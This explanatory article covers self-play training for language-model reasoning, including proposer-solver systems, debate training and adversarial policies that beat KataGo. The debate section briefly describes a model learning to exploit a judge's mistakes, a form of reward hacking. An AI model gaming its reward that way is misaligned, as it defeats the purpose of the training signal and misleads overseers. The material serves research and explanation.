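# Failure modes of self-play training for language model reasoning

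## What is self-play, and how does it train language models to reason?

In self-play, a machine-learning system trains on tasks or against opponents that come from itself, its earlier versions, or partners training alongside it. The method became well known through programs that learned board games by playing against themselves, such as TD-Gammon (backgammon, 1990s) and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (Go, 2017). Since 2025, several research groups have applied it to language models to improve their reasoning in mathematics and code. The model writes problems and then solves them, plays a game against itself, or argues with itself before a judge. The method is attractive because nobody has to write and label thousands of training problems by hand. Test scores have risen, but training has also failed, both in ways already known from games and in new ones.

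### Reinforcement learning on a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It draws each token at random from probabilities determined by its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. The same question can therefore get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Reinforcement learning uses this variation by sampling several answers to a question, scoring each one, and changing the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. If a fixed check produces the score, such as a comparison with a known answer, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

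"High-scoring" needs a point of comparison. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. Each answer gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

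The update raises the probability of each token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative advantage. Two other terms in the formula keep each update small and the model close to a reference copy. Because GRPO scores each answer only relative to its group, it usually needs many more samples per question than PPO, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question.

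Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training therefore pushes each right answer up three times as strongly as it pushes each wrong one down, and the total push is equal in both directions because there are three times as many wrong answers.

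### Why a fixed set of problems runs out

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the weights do not change. Whether the model learns from a problem therefore depends on the solve rate, s, which is the share of its sampled attempts at that problem that the check marks correct. The training program has only this estimate of the model's true chance of success, and with eight attempts the estimate can take only nine values, from 0/8 to 8/8, as *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) notes. If the model solves a problem 95 percent of the time, all eight attempts will be correct in about two groups out of three.

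Even the remaining third of those groups contributes little. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) derives that the size of the learning signal scales with √(s(1 − s)), where s is the model's true chance of success. This value is 0.5 for a problem the model solves half the time, about 0.22 for one it solves 95 percent of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves.

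As a model improves on a fixed set of problems, it therefore learns nothing from more and more of them. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, recorded a steady rise during training in the number of questions with only correct answers. Its developers responded by drawing extra questions and discarding those with a solve rate of 0 or 1, so that every question left in the batch provided some training signal. This saves computation but adds no new problems. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) says plateaus could usually be traced to questions that were too easy, questions that were effectively impossible within the allowed attempts, or faulty checks that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) cites diagnostic work in which vanishing advantages strongly predicted stalled training.

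Self-play is meant to supply problems or opponents that get harder as the model gets better. If a model writes the problems, the writer has to keep learning too. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) trained a model to prove theorems written by a second role. When the researchers froze the writing role, the prover quickly learned all it could from the writer's theorems.

### Three forms of self-play

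Self-play on language games most closely resembles the older work on Go and backgammon. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had one model play both sides of noughts and crosses, Kuhn Poker (a tiny version of poker) and a simple negotiation game, with all moves written as text. Players receive a reward only when the game ends and its rules determine the result. The winner receives +1 and the loser −1, while a draw gives both 0. The reward does not measure mathematical ability, but Liu and colleagues hoped that habits useful in the games, such as working through cases or calculating expected values, would carry over to other reasoning.

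In the proposer-solver form, which descends from work on control and robotics, one role (the proposer) writes problems and another (the solver) attempts them. The solver earns reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns reward for problems of a suitable difficulty, which the training program measures by the solver's solve rate. The systems differ most in the verifier, which determines which answers are correct. It may run a program, use a proof checker, or only take a vote among the solver's own answers. Most recent systems take the proposer-solver form. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applied it to models that search for information, and *MM-Zero* (2026) applied it to models that interpret images, adding a third role that writes the code to draw the pictures. *LongZero* (2026) also lists extensions to games and agents.

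In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed overseeing AI by having two agents take turns making short statements about a question, after which a human judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. They hoped that people could judge a debate about a question too complicated for them to judge directly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model this way on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. In one role, Alice, the model writes a solution, and in the other, Bob, it writes a critique of that solution. The judge, whose weights never change, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is the rest, so six votes out of eight give Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Kenton and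 colleagues had the true answers but used them in the debate runs only for measurement. The rewards in training depended only on the judge's votes, and a model can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. Doing so is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

### One training step in Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a proposer-solver system around short Python programs. Each task consists of a program, an input, and the output the program returns for that input. In deduction tasks, the solver sees the program and input and predicts the output. In abduction tasks, it sees the program and output and finds an input that produces that output. In induction tasks, it sees some input-output pairs and a short description, and has to write a program that also works on pairs it has not seen.

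A step starts with the model acting as proposer. For a deduction or abduction task, the training program shows it a few earlier tasks from a store and asks for a new program and input that differ from them. (The store began with one program that returns its input unchanged, from which the untrained model wrote the first tasks.) Python then runs the proposed program. The system rejects the task if the program crashes, uses packages listed as risky, or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the program's output completes the task, so the proposer never has to get the answer to its own problem right.

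The same model, given a different prompt, then attempts the task several times, and Python checks each attempt. In one abduction task from Zhao and colleagues' paper, the program searches a list for a run of numbers with a given sum, and the solver has to find an input that makes the program return 1. After several failed guesses, the solver found the list 2, −1, 1 with a target sum of 1. Python accepted this answer because the program returned 1, even though the proposer had used a different input. A reward that comes from a check outside the model is called a grounded reward.

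The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. A single update then adjusts the shared weights for both roles. Zhao and colleagues compare each reward with the average for the same role and type of task, which gives six averages, whereas plain GRPO compares it with the rewards of other attempts at the same problem. This change does not help with problems whose solve rate is 0 or 1, because every attempt earns the same reward and the resulting changes to the weights cancel out on average. The system also subtracts points for badly formatted output.

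### One training step in R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed *R-Zero* to work without a Python interpreter or any other outside check. They start with two copies of one model and train them separately, in alternation.

The proposer, called the Challenger, trains first while the solver stays frozen. The Challenger is prompted to write a new competition problem that fewer than 30 percent of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver answers each problem ten times, and the most frequent answer becomes the label, whether or not it is correct. The share of the ten answers that match the label is used as an estimate of the solve rate. The Challenger's reward depends on that share, with a penalty subtracted if the problem resembles others in the same batch. GRPO updates the Challenger's weights for five steps.

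The Challenger is then frozen and writes 8,000 candidate problems, and the solver again answers each one ten times. A problem enters the training set only if between three and seven of the ten answers agree. Such a filter on proposed problems is a data gate. Huang and colleagues use it to remove problems that are too easy or too hard, along with many badly posed ones, on which answers tend to scatter. The solver trains on the remaining problems for fifteen GRPO steps, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. This is a self-consistency reward because it measures agreement with the model's own other answers, so a wrong majority answer gets the same reward as a correct one. The cycle then repeats.

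### What the proposer earns

Absolute Zero gives the proposer a reward of 1 − s, or zero if s = 0 or s = 1. Before a penalty for repetition, R-Zero gives a reward of 1 − 2 × |s − ½|, which is highest at s = ½ and falls linearly to zero at s = 0 and s = 1.

If the solver gets a problem right in 2 of 8 attempts, s = 0.25. Absolute Zero's proposer then earns a reward of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, while R-Zero's earns 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

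| Attempts marked correct, out of 8 | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

In the R-Zero column, "marked correct" means "agrees with the most frequent answer". At least one answer always does, so the case in the top row cannot occur there. A result of 2 of 8 means that no answer came up more than twice, so the solver gave at least four different answers to the same problem.

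Both formulas give no reward for trivial problems, but they differ on hard ones. Zhao and colleagues describe their target as moderate difficulty, yet their formula gives the highest reward to a problem that the solver gets right exactly once, and none to a problem it never gets right. Huang and colleagues justify the peak at one half with a theoretical result that the variance of the solver's reward, s(1 − s), sets a lower bound on how far the solver is from optimal. This variance is largest at s = ½. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses a cruder rule that gives the proposer a reward of 1 unless the answers all agree or all differ, so the problem with 2 of 8 would receive the full reward.

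The one direct comparison does not support the theory's preference for a peak at one half. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, put R-Zero's formula into Absolute Zero and changed nothing else. Final validation accuracy fell by 2 percent, and they concluded that R-Zero's gains must come from its other parts. A small difference in a single system with fairly small models hardly settles which formula is better, but it suggests that the choice matters less than the derivations imply. Training the proposer at all made only a modest difference in Absolute Zero, where the overall score was 46.8 with training and 45.4 with a proposer that was prompted but never rewarded. It mattered more in R-Zero, where a solver trained on an untrained Challenger's problems averaged 45.0 in mathematics, against about 49 for the full system.

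### One model with two prompts, or two models

*Absolute Zero*, *SPIRAL*, *Self-Questioning Language Models* and the debate experiments all use a single set of weights for both roles, and only the prompt tells the model which role to play. This saves memory, but every update for one role also changes the other, so the opponent or problem-writer changes whenever the player does. Liu and colleagues had to keep a separate average reward for each role in each game because some roles have an advantage unrelated to skill, such as moving first in noughts and crosses. Without this correction, their models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 steps. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable.

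R-Zero keeps two sets of weights, and Huang and colleagues tested whether that helps. With separate models, the solver's average in mathematics peaked at 49.1 after three rounds. With one shared model, it peaked at 47.3 after the first round and then declined. Sharing weights also made the labels less accurate. In the first round, 63.4 percent of the majority answers used as labels were correct, compared with 71.0 percent with separate weights. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself. The comparison covers only one model, which has four billion weights. R-Zero also relies on the solver for labels, whereas Absolute Zero gets them from Python, so sharing weights should not make the labels less accurate there.

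### The reported gains

Zhao and colleagues raised a seven-billion-weight coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Huang and colleagues reported that their four-billion-weight model rose from 42.6 to 49.1 in mathematics. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, ran R-Zero again on a broader set of tests and measured a similar rise, from 41.9 to 48.2. *SPIRAL* raised the same four-billion-weight model from 34.0 to 44.5 on its own set of eight tests. Chen and colleagues raised accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 79 to 95 percent. Debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for training with the same judge but no critic and 77.3 percent for training on the true answers. For Absolute Zero, at least, the gain may be mostly in reliability. Chae and colleagues found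 that the trained model did better than the original with few attempts at a problem, but the original did as well or slightly better with many.

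## Why does self-play in games cycle and leave players open to exploitation?

A program that trains against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, but it can beat each previous version without getting better at the game. Some learners cycle through strategies, each of which beats the one before it. Others become far stronger than any human and still lose to an opponent that has searched for their weaknesses. Game theory provides terms for describing both failures.

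### Zero-sum games, equilibrium and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as Go, noughts and crosses or two-player poker, one player gains exactly what the other loses. A strategy specifies the player's move, or the probability of each possible move, in every situation. A trained network is a strategy in this sense.

A best response to a fixed strategy is a strategy that does best against it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by switching. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the first player the same average payoff, called the value of the game. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets at least their equilibrium payoff on average, whatever the opponent does.

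A strategy's exploitability is the amount that a best response wins against it, beyond the value of the game. It is zero for an equilibrium strategy and positive for any other. Exploitability measures how a player does against the opponent best able to beat it, while a win rate or rating only reflects the opponents it has met.

Games also differ in whether strategies can be ranked from weakest to strongest. They can be ranked in a transitive game, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as one in which A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. In a non-transitive game, this rule fails for at least one set of three strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, the simplest example.

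### Rock-paper-scissors with numbers

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win score +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If a player chooses rock 50 percent of the time, paper 30 percent and scissors 20 percent, the best response is to always play paper. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so it scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per round on average. Always playing rock scores 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and always playing scissors scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The value of the game is zero, so the player's exploitability is 0.3. Only playing each move one third of the time reduces exploitability to zero.

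Now take a learner that begins with rock and, in every round, switches to the best response to its latest self.

| Round | Strategy | Payoff against the previous round's strategy | Payoff against the strategy two rounds back | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | +1 | – | 1 |
| 3 | Scissors | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | Rock | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | Paper | +1 | −1 | 1 |
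| 6 | Scissors | +1 | −1 | 1 |

Each new strategy is the best response to the previous one, so the learner always beats its predecessor. But its exploitability stays at 1, the worst possible score, and by round 4 it has returned to the strategy it started with.

Smaller steps do not solve the problem. A learner that shifts its probabilities only slightly towards the better move circles around the equal mixture instead of jumping from one move to another. In *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) ran this gradual version for 5,000 steps, by which time both players had drifted into choosing a single move almost all the time. The final exploitability, the sum of what each player could gain by switching, was 1.999 out of a maximum of 2 for this game.

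The learner's strategies cycle, but their average over rounds 1 to 3 plays each move one third of the time, which is the equilibrium. Fictitious play makes use of this by having players respond to the average of their opponents' past play. However, a laboratory that trains a neural network usually keeps the last version, which cycles, rather than an average.

### Splitting a game into a ladder and a circle

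Most games are neither a pure ladder nor pure rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that a symmetric zero-sum game between trained agents is always the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. They write φ(v, w) for the score of agent v against agent w, so that φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). In the transitive part, every agent has a rating f, and the score is the difference between two ratings:

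φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In the cyclic part of a game, each agent's score averages to zero over all opponents, so a win against one opponent always comes with losses to others.

For example, suppose that A beats B by 0.5 on average, B beats C by 0.5, and C beats A by 0.2. Averaging each agent's scores against all three (with 0 against itself) gives ratings of 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C. These ratings rank A first and C last, even though C beats A. If ratings alone determined the results, A would beat B by 0.1, B would beat C by 0.1 and A would beat C by 0.2. Subtracting these predictions from the actual scores leaves a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.4.

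The split explains why self-play works well in some games. In chess and Go, the Elo rating system models the chance of winning as an S-shaped function of the difference in ratings. Against a much weaker opponent, the chance is close to 1 and hardly changes when the learner improves, so training gets almost no signal. A language model has the same problem with questions it nearly always answers correctly. Self-play avoids this problem by keeping the opponent at the learner's level.

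But self-play also relies on the assumption that a version that beats its predecessor will beat all the earlier versions too. This assumption holds when players' ratings determine the results. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that when the cyclic part of a game is large, a sequence of local improvements can add up to no overall improvement. They expect strategic cycles mostly in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, such as poker and StarCraft.

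Cycles are also easy to miss. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is the better move. The same mistake is possible with any finite set of players, because the set may not include the strategy that completes the cycle.

### Why cycles are thickest at middling skill

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) showed that the cyclic part, whose size the theorem does not give, is enormous in games that people play. It proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each of which loses to the next.

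The proof constructs the strategies explicitly. Each strategy has an identity number, which the players communicate to each other through their opening moves. Both then consult a table, fixed in advance, of which number should beat which, and the player listed as the loser deliberately loses. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one very long cycle. The length of the cycle depends on how much information the players can exchange before the result is settled. They can exchange at least 1,000 bits using half a Go board, but only about 5.6 bits in noughts and crosses, which is enough for any pattern among 47 strategies.

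Czarnecki and colleagues point out that no sensible person plays this way. Strategies that throw games on a signal are weak, though not as weak as strategies that try to lose every time, so the giant cycles belong somewhere in the middle of the scale of skill. From this they hypothesized that real games are shaped like a spinning top, where height is strength and width is the number of strategies that beat one another in circles. The shape narrows at the top because near-perfect players have few styles left that differ in their results, and at the bottom because few strategies manage to lose to everybody.

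They tested it on nine real games. For games they could sample directly, they created about 1,000 players per game from standard search programs by varying the search depth and random seed, including some players built to lose. From the table of results, they took the strategies that an equilibrium would mix together, called these the first layer, removed them, and repeated this on the rest. The layers were largest at middling strength and shrank toward both the weakest and the strongest play, though in Go on a 3×3 board the strongest layer still held more than one style. In Colonel Blotto, which game theorists devised to study how to divide limited resources, the layers instead kept growing as skill increased.

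This is encouraging for self-play, because a learner that starts strong, or climbs past the middle, should run into fewer cycles as it improves. But *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) reexamined results from AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, and found that the number of cycles was strongly related to the strength of the strategies, unlike in the board game Hex. Also, the search programs in the sample all tried to play well or badly in general, and none had trained to beat one particular opponent. Such a sample would not include a weak specialist that might beat a strong player.

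### A weak player that beats KataGo

Such specialists exist in Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from those moves. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best humans.

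In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tried to approximate a best response to KataGo. They froze KataGo and trained a second network, the attacker, from random weights, using only the attacker's own moves in games against KataGo. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required the ability to run KataGo but no access to its weights. An untrained attacker would have lost every game to the full program, so training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker started to win.

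The first attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. A game ends when both sides pass, and the attacker had learned to get KataGo to pass while the attacker's stray stones still kept KataGo's largest territory from counting. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing whenever that could change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

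Researchers trained another attacker against the repaired KataGo, using about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo did not search. With 4,096 visits, the repaired KataGo lost 95.7 percent of games and the original version lost 973 out of 1,000. The attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour even on expensive home hardware.

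The attacker plays poorly enough that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Researchers call this the "cyclic" attack because of the ring of stones, not because strategies cycle. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The method worked even when the bot started with nine extra stones.

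The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. Wang and colleagues note that the spinning-top picture would have predicted mostly transitive results for a player this strong. The cycle can be consistent with that picture, because the top narrows as play approaches equilibrium, and KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents does not show that it is near equilibrium. If wins score +1 and losses −1, the attacker's 97.3 percent win rate is worth about 0.95 per game. KataGo's exploitability is therefore at least 0.95 out of a possible 1, assuming the game is even at the start. A player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors has an exploitability of 1, but KataGo's exploit was much harder to find, taking more than 2,200 GPU-days of computation.

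KataGo's later versions are stronger than its earlier ones, so its self-play had not cycled. Its weakness lay in positions that rarely came up when it played itself. Wang and colleagues argue that self-play tends to find and remove easy exploits but leave hard ones. Weaknesses also differed between versions. An attacker that beat the latest network also did well against one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one.

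### What retraining repaired

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network when KataGo used 32 visits per move, but won 119 of 2,050 when KataGo used one. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the retrained networks, and it began winning again with a slightly different version of the ring attack.

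In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than twice as much of the special training. They also built their own defence by alternately training KataGo against the latest attacker and the attacker against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds.

| KataGo version | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
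|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original ring attack | 32 | 0% (of 50 games) |
| May 2023 | Ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Ring attack, trained further | 100,000 | 17.5% (of 40 games) |
| December 2023 | Ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
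| After nine rounds | New ring attack from an early attacker | 512 | 81% |

In the gift attack, which involves no ring, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions blocks the recapture. KataGo trained under that rule, and its network's input marks the moves the rule forbids.

The nine-round experiment shows that a player can be exploitable without cycling. After each round, given a modest amount of search, the new KataGo usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. Each new attacker could also generally beat the earlier KataGos, so both sides made steady progress against their past opponents. Yet Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions, and it won four out of five games against the defended program with less than 5 percent of the computation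 that had gone into that program. To a human, its ring is only a minor variation on the earlier ones.

Retraining did make attacks harder, in that Wang and colleagues needed more computation for each point of win rate than they had against the undefended program. They thought it plausible that far more retraining of this kind would make an exploit impractical to find. In both studies, more search by KataGo also generally lowered the attackers' success.

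Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches. They trained a professional-level program around a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of the board directly, and ring attacks beat it as well. That left self-play as a likely cause. An opponent that is equally strong and assesses positions the same way may never expose the learner's mistaken assessment of rings. The argument that self-play is the cause relies on elimination, and a direct test would need an equally strong program that had learned another way.

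No later work appears to have produced a Go program that withstands new attackers. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still uses the original KataGo attack as an example of the problem. It also describes a way to find exploits with less compute, by searching for a varied set of difficult situations without training an attacker.

### Pulling the learner back towards its own average

Since the average strategy settles down while the latest one circles, an obvious remedy for cycling is to tie the latest strategy to the average. Savcı's method, GARIP, does this after every update:

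new strategy = (1 − β) × updated strategy + β × average of past strategies

With the default β = 0.02, each step removes 2 percent of the distance between the learner's strategy and its average. Savcı proves that, close to an equilibrium, this turns a circling path into one that spirals inwards. This pull towards the average disappears at the equilibrium, where the strategy equals its average, whereas a pull towards a fixed strategy would persist there and hold the learner slightly off the equilibrium.

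GARIP, which combines averaging with an improved update rule, reduced exploitability in rock-paper-scissors from 1.999 to 0.0003. The update rule alone reached 0.0004, so averaging added little there. Averaging made more difference in a larger game with ten moves per player and random payoffs, where the update rule alone reached 0.063 and GARIP reached 0.003.

For board games, Savcı used small neural networks without search and replaced the formula with a penalty for departing from a running average of recent networks. To measure success, Savcı estimated how exploitable each player was after training by freezing it, training a new opponent against it for 400 updates, and recording how often that opponent won.

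| Game | Opponent's win rate after plain self-play | Opponent's win rate after GARIP | Change during plain self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.90 to 0.82 |
| Othello | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.97 to 0.93 |
| Animal Shogi (a 3×4 board) | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.52 to 0.28 |
| Hex (an 11×11 board) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 to 0.93 |

In Animal Shogi, plain self-play became steadily harder to exploit, and averaging only did harm. The plain player won 59 percent of direct games against the GARIP player. In Connect Four and Othello, plain self-play remained easy to beat, and averaging helped a great deal. Savcı concludes that a moving reference helps only where plain self-play cycles and the learner can master the game.

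The results fit that rule, but the evidence for cycling in the board games is indirect. A player that stays exploitable may be cycling, or it may not be learning. Savcı attributes the equally flat curve in Hex to a lack of learning. Matches between late and early versions of the same Connect Four player would help distinguish the two explanations. The new opponents also had little training, so the true exploitability is probably higher than the table shows.

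If the average used as the reference changes too slowly, it pulls the learner back towards outdated play. In the Coin Game, another test environment, 75 percent of runs with the slowest averaging ended in an exploitable player, compared with none of the 40 runs at the default speed.

### Language models trained on games

The three games in *SPIRAL* cover both kinds of structure. In noughts and crosses, two perfect players always draw, so there is a highest level of skill to reach. Kuhn Poker has hidden cards, and good play requires bluffing at the right frequency. If a player never bluffs, the opponent learns to fold against every bet, which makes bluffing profitable. The opponent then learns to call, and bluffing stops being profitable. A learner that always adapts to its latest self could repeat this cycle indefinitely.

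Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training against fixed opponents. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. Against fixed language models (Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite), the learner improved at first and then reached a plateau. The model trained against Gemini won 0 percent of games against it at step 16, 37.5 percent at step 128 and 62.5 percent at step 384. At the same steps, the self-play model won 52.3, 51.7 and 50.9 percent of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate against Gemini as a sign that the learner was exploiting one opponent's habits, and the self-play win rates near 50 percent as a sign that self-play kept presenting a fresh challenge.

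The second series could come from a model that was steadily improving, slowly circling, or no longer learning. If the games followed Elo ratings, a model that won about 51.6 percent of games against the version from 16 steps earlier would, over 24 such intervals, build up odds of nearly 5 to 1 and beat the first version in about 83 percent of games. A slowly circling model could show the same small advantage at every check and end up no better than it began. A model that had stopped learning would also score close to 50 percent. Even a rising win rate would be weak evidence of overall improvement, since the rock-paper-scissors learner beats its predecessor every time. Matches between versions hundreds of steps apart would distinguish these cases better.

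Results against outside opponents are better evidence of progress. Liu and colleagues tested the model trained on all three games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, which it had not faced in training. Its win rate rose from 17.5 to 54.3 percent in noughts and crosses, from 21.5 to 53.9 percent in Kuhn Poker and from 15.6 to 33.2 percent in negotiation, so self-play had done more than cycle between strategies. Part of the rise probably came from learning to make legal moves in the required format, because the untrained model did worse than a program that chose moves at random in noughts and crosses and Kuhn Poker. Over six games, three of them new to it, the trained model had a win rate of 59.5 percent, compared with 57.6 percent for an ordinary instruction-tuned model with no self-play on games.

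Self-play on a small set of games also teaches less as draws become more common. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained four models to imitate a larger model's play, then repeated this kind of training on each. On the three *SPIRAL* games, draws rose from 7–13 percent of games at the start to 25–31 percent after 200 steps. A game that always ends in a draw teaches no more than a problem the solver always gets right. Frequent draws also don't show that the model plays soundly, because two copies of it may share the same blind spot.

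Li and colleagues responded by having a language model write more games. The model could write only the rules of play, within templates whose scoring code it could not change. A second model reprogrammed each game from its description, and the researchers rejected any game whose two programs gave different results. This produced 26 new games, and changing their rules, board sizes and notation brought the total to 336 variants. On the larger collection, draws stayed between 3 and 15 percent.

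The new games improved reasoning, but most of the gain came before self-play began. For a model with four billion weights, imitating the larger model's games raised the average score on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5 to 62.5, and self-play then raised it to 64.9. The gain from self-play depended on a new way of calculating the average reward against which each result is compared. With a separate running average for each variant and role, as in *SPIRAL*, the score reached only 62.7, because the model played each variant too rarely for its average to be reliable.

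Li and colleagues also measured playing strength on 54 variants that the models had not trained on. The model trained on the larger collection won 62.7 percent of best-of-three series against the one trained on the *SPIRAL* games, but it had already been the better player before self-play began. Self-play raised the larger-collection model's share of series won against an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size from 39.7 to 42.5 percent, still under half. The model trained on the *SPIRAL* games rose from 26.7 to 33.5 percent, and it lost about a quarter of its grid games through illegal moves or by running out of space to answer.

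None of these measurements is a test of exploitability. KataGo also had an excellent record against outside opponents, and its weakness appeared only when researchers trained a player solely to beat it. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a language model that learned to reason by playing games. The closest result comes from safety training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that its trained attacker succeeded in 11.3 percent of attempts against the defender it was trained with, and in 40.9 percent against a model from another self-play method.

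A weakness at Kuhn Poker would matter little to someone who wants a model that is better at mathematics, and the reasoning tests measure mathematical ability directly. It would still be useful to know whether the model cycles, because relearning an abandoned strategy wastes training steps. Testing this in Kuhn Poker would take little compute. The game has only twelve situations in which a player must decide, so researchers could sample a model's choices in each and calculate its exploitability without training an opponent. Savcı made the exact calculation for small networks. Repeating it at intervals during a language model's training would show whether the model was approaching equilibrium or cycling.

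## Does the game between proposer and solver reward useful problems?

In Go, an equilibrium strategy is close to what developers want, because no opponent can beat it on average and the payoff is winning. When one player writes the problems, the two players can reach an equilibrium without the solver learning anything. Suppose the proposer earns whatever the solver loses and may pose any problem. If it poses an impossible one, any solver, untrained or expert, scores zero whatever it does. Neither side can then gain by changing its strategy, so the two are in equilibrium.

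Most proposer-solver systems therefore drop the zero-sum form and reward the proposer for problems of suitable difficulty. This removes the reward for impossible problems, but the zero-sum guarantee no longer holds, and neither player's reward measures whether a problem teaches anything useful outside the game.

### A setter who must do the task first

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, kept impossible tasks out by making the setter perform each task. One role, Alice, moves an agent around a simulated world and then stops. The other, Bob, must either undo what she did or repeat it from the same starting point. Bob loses reward for every step he takes. If Alice took t_A steps and Bob t_B, her reward is proportional to

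max(0, t_B − t_A)

Alice therefore does best with tasks that are quick for her and slow for Bob.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that, in simple worlds, Bob is as fast as possible at every task when the game is at equilibrium. Alice earns no reward at equilibrium, because if Bob took longer than she did on some task, he could gain by switching to a faster route. If Bob were slow at a task Alice never sets, she could earn a reward by setting it and performing it by the fastest route, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

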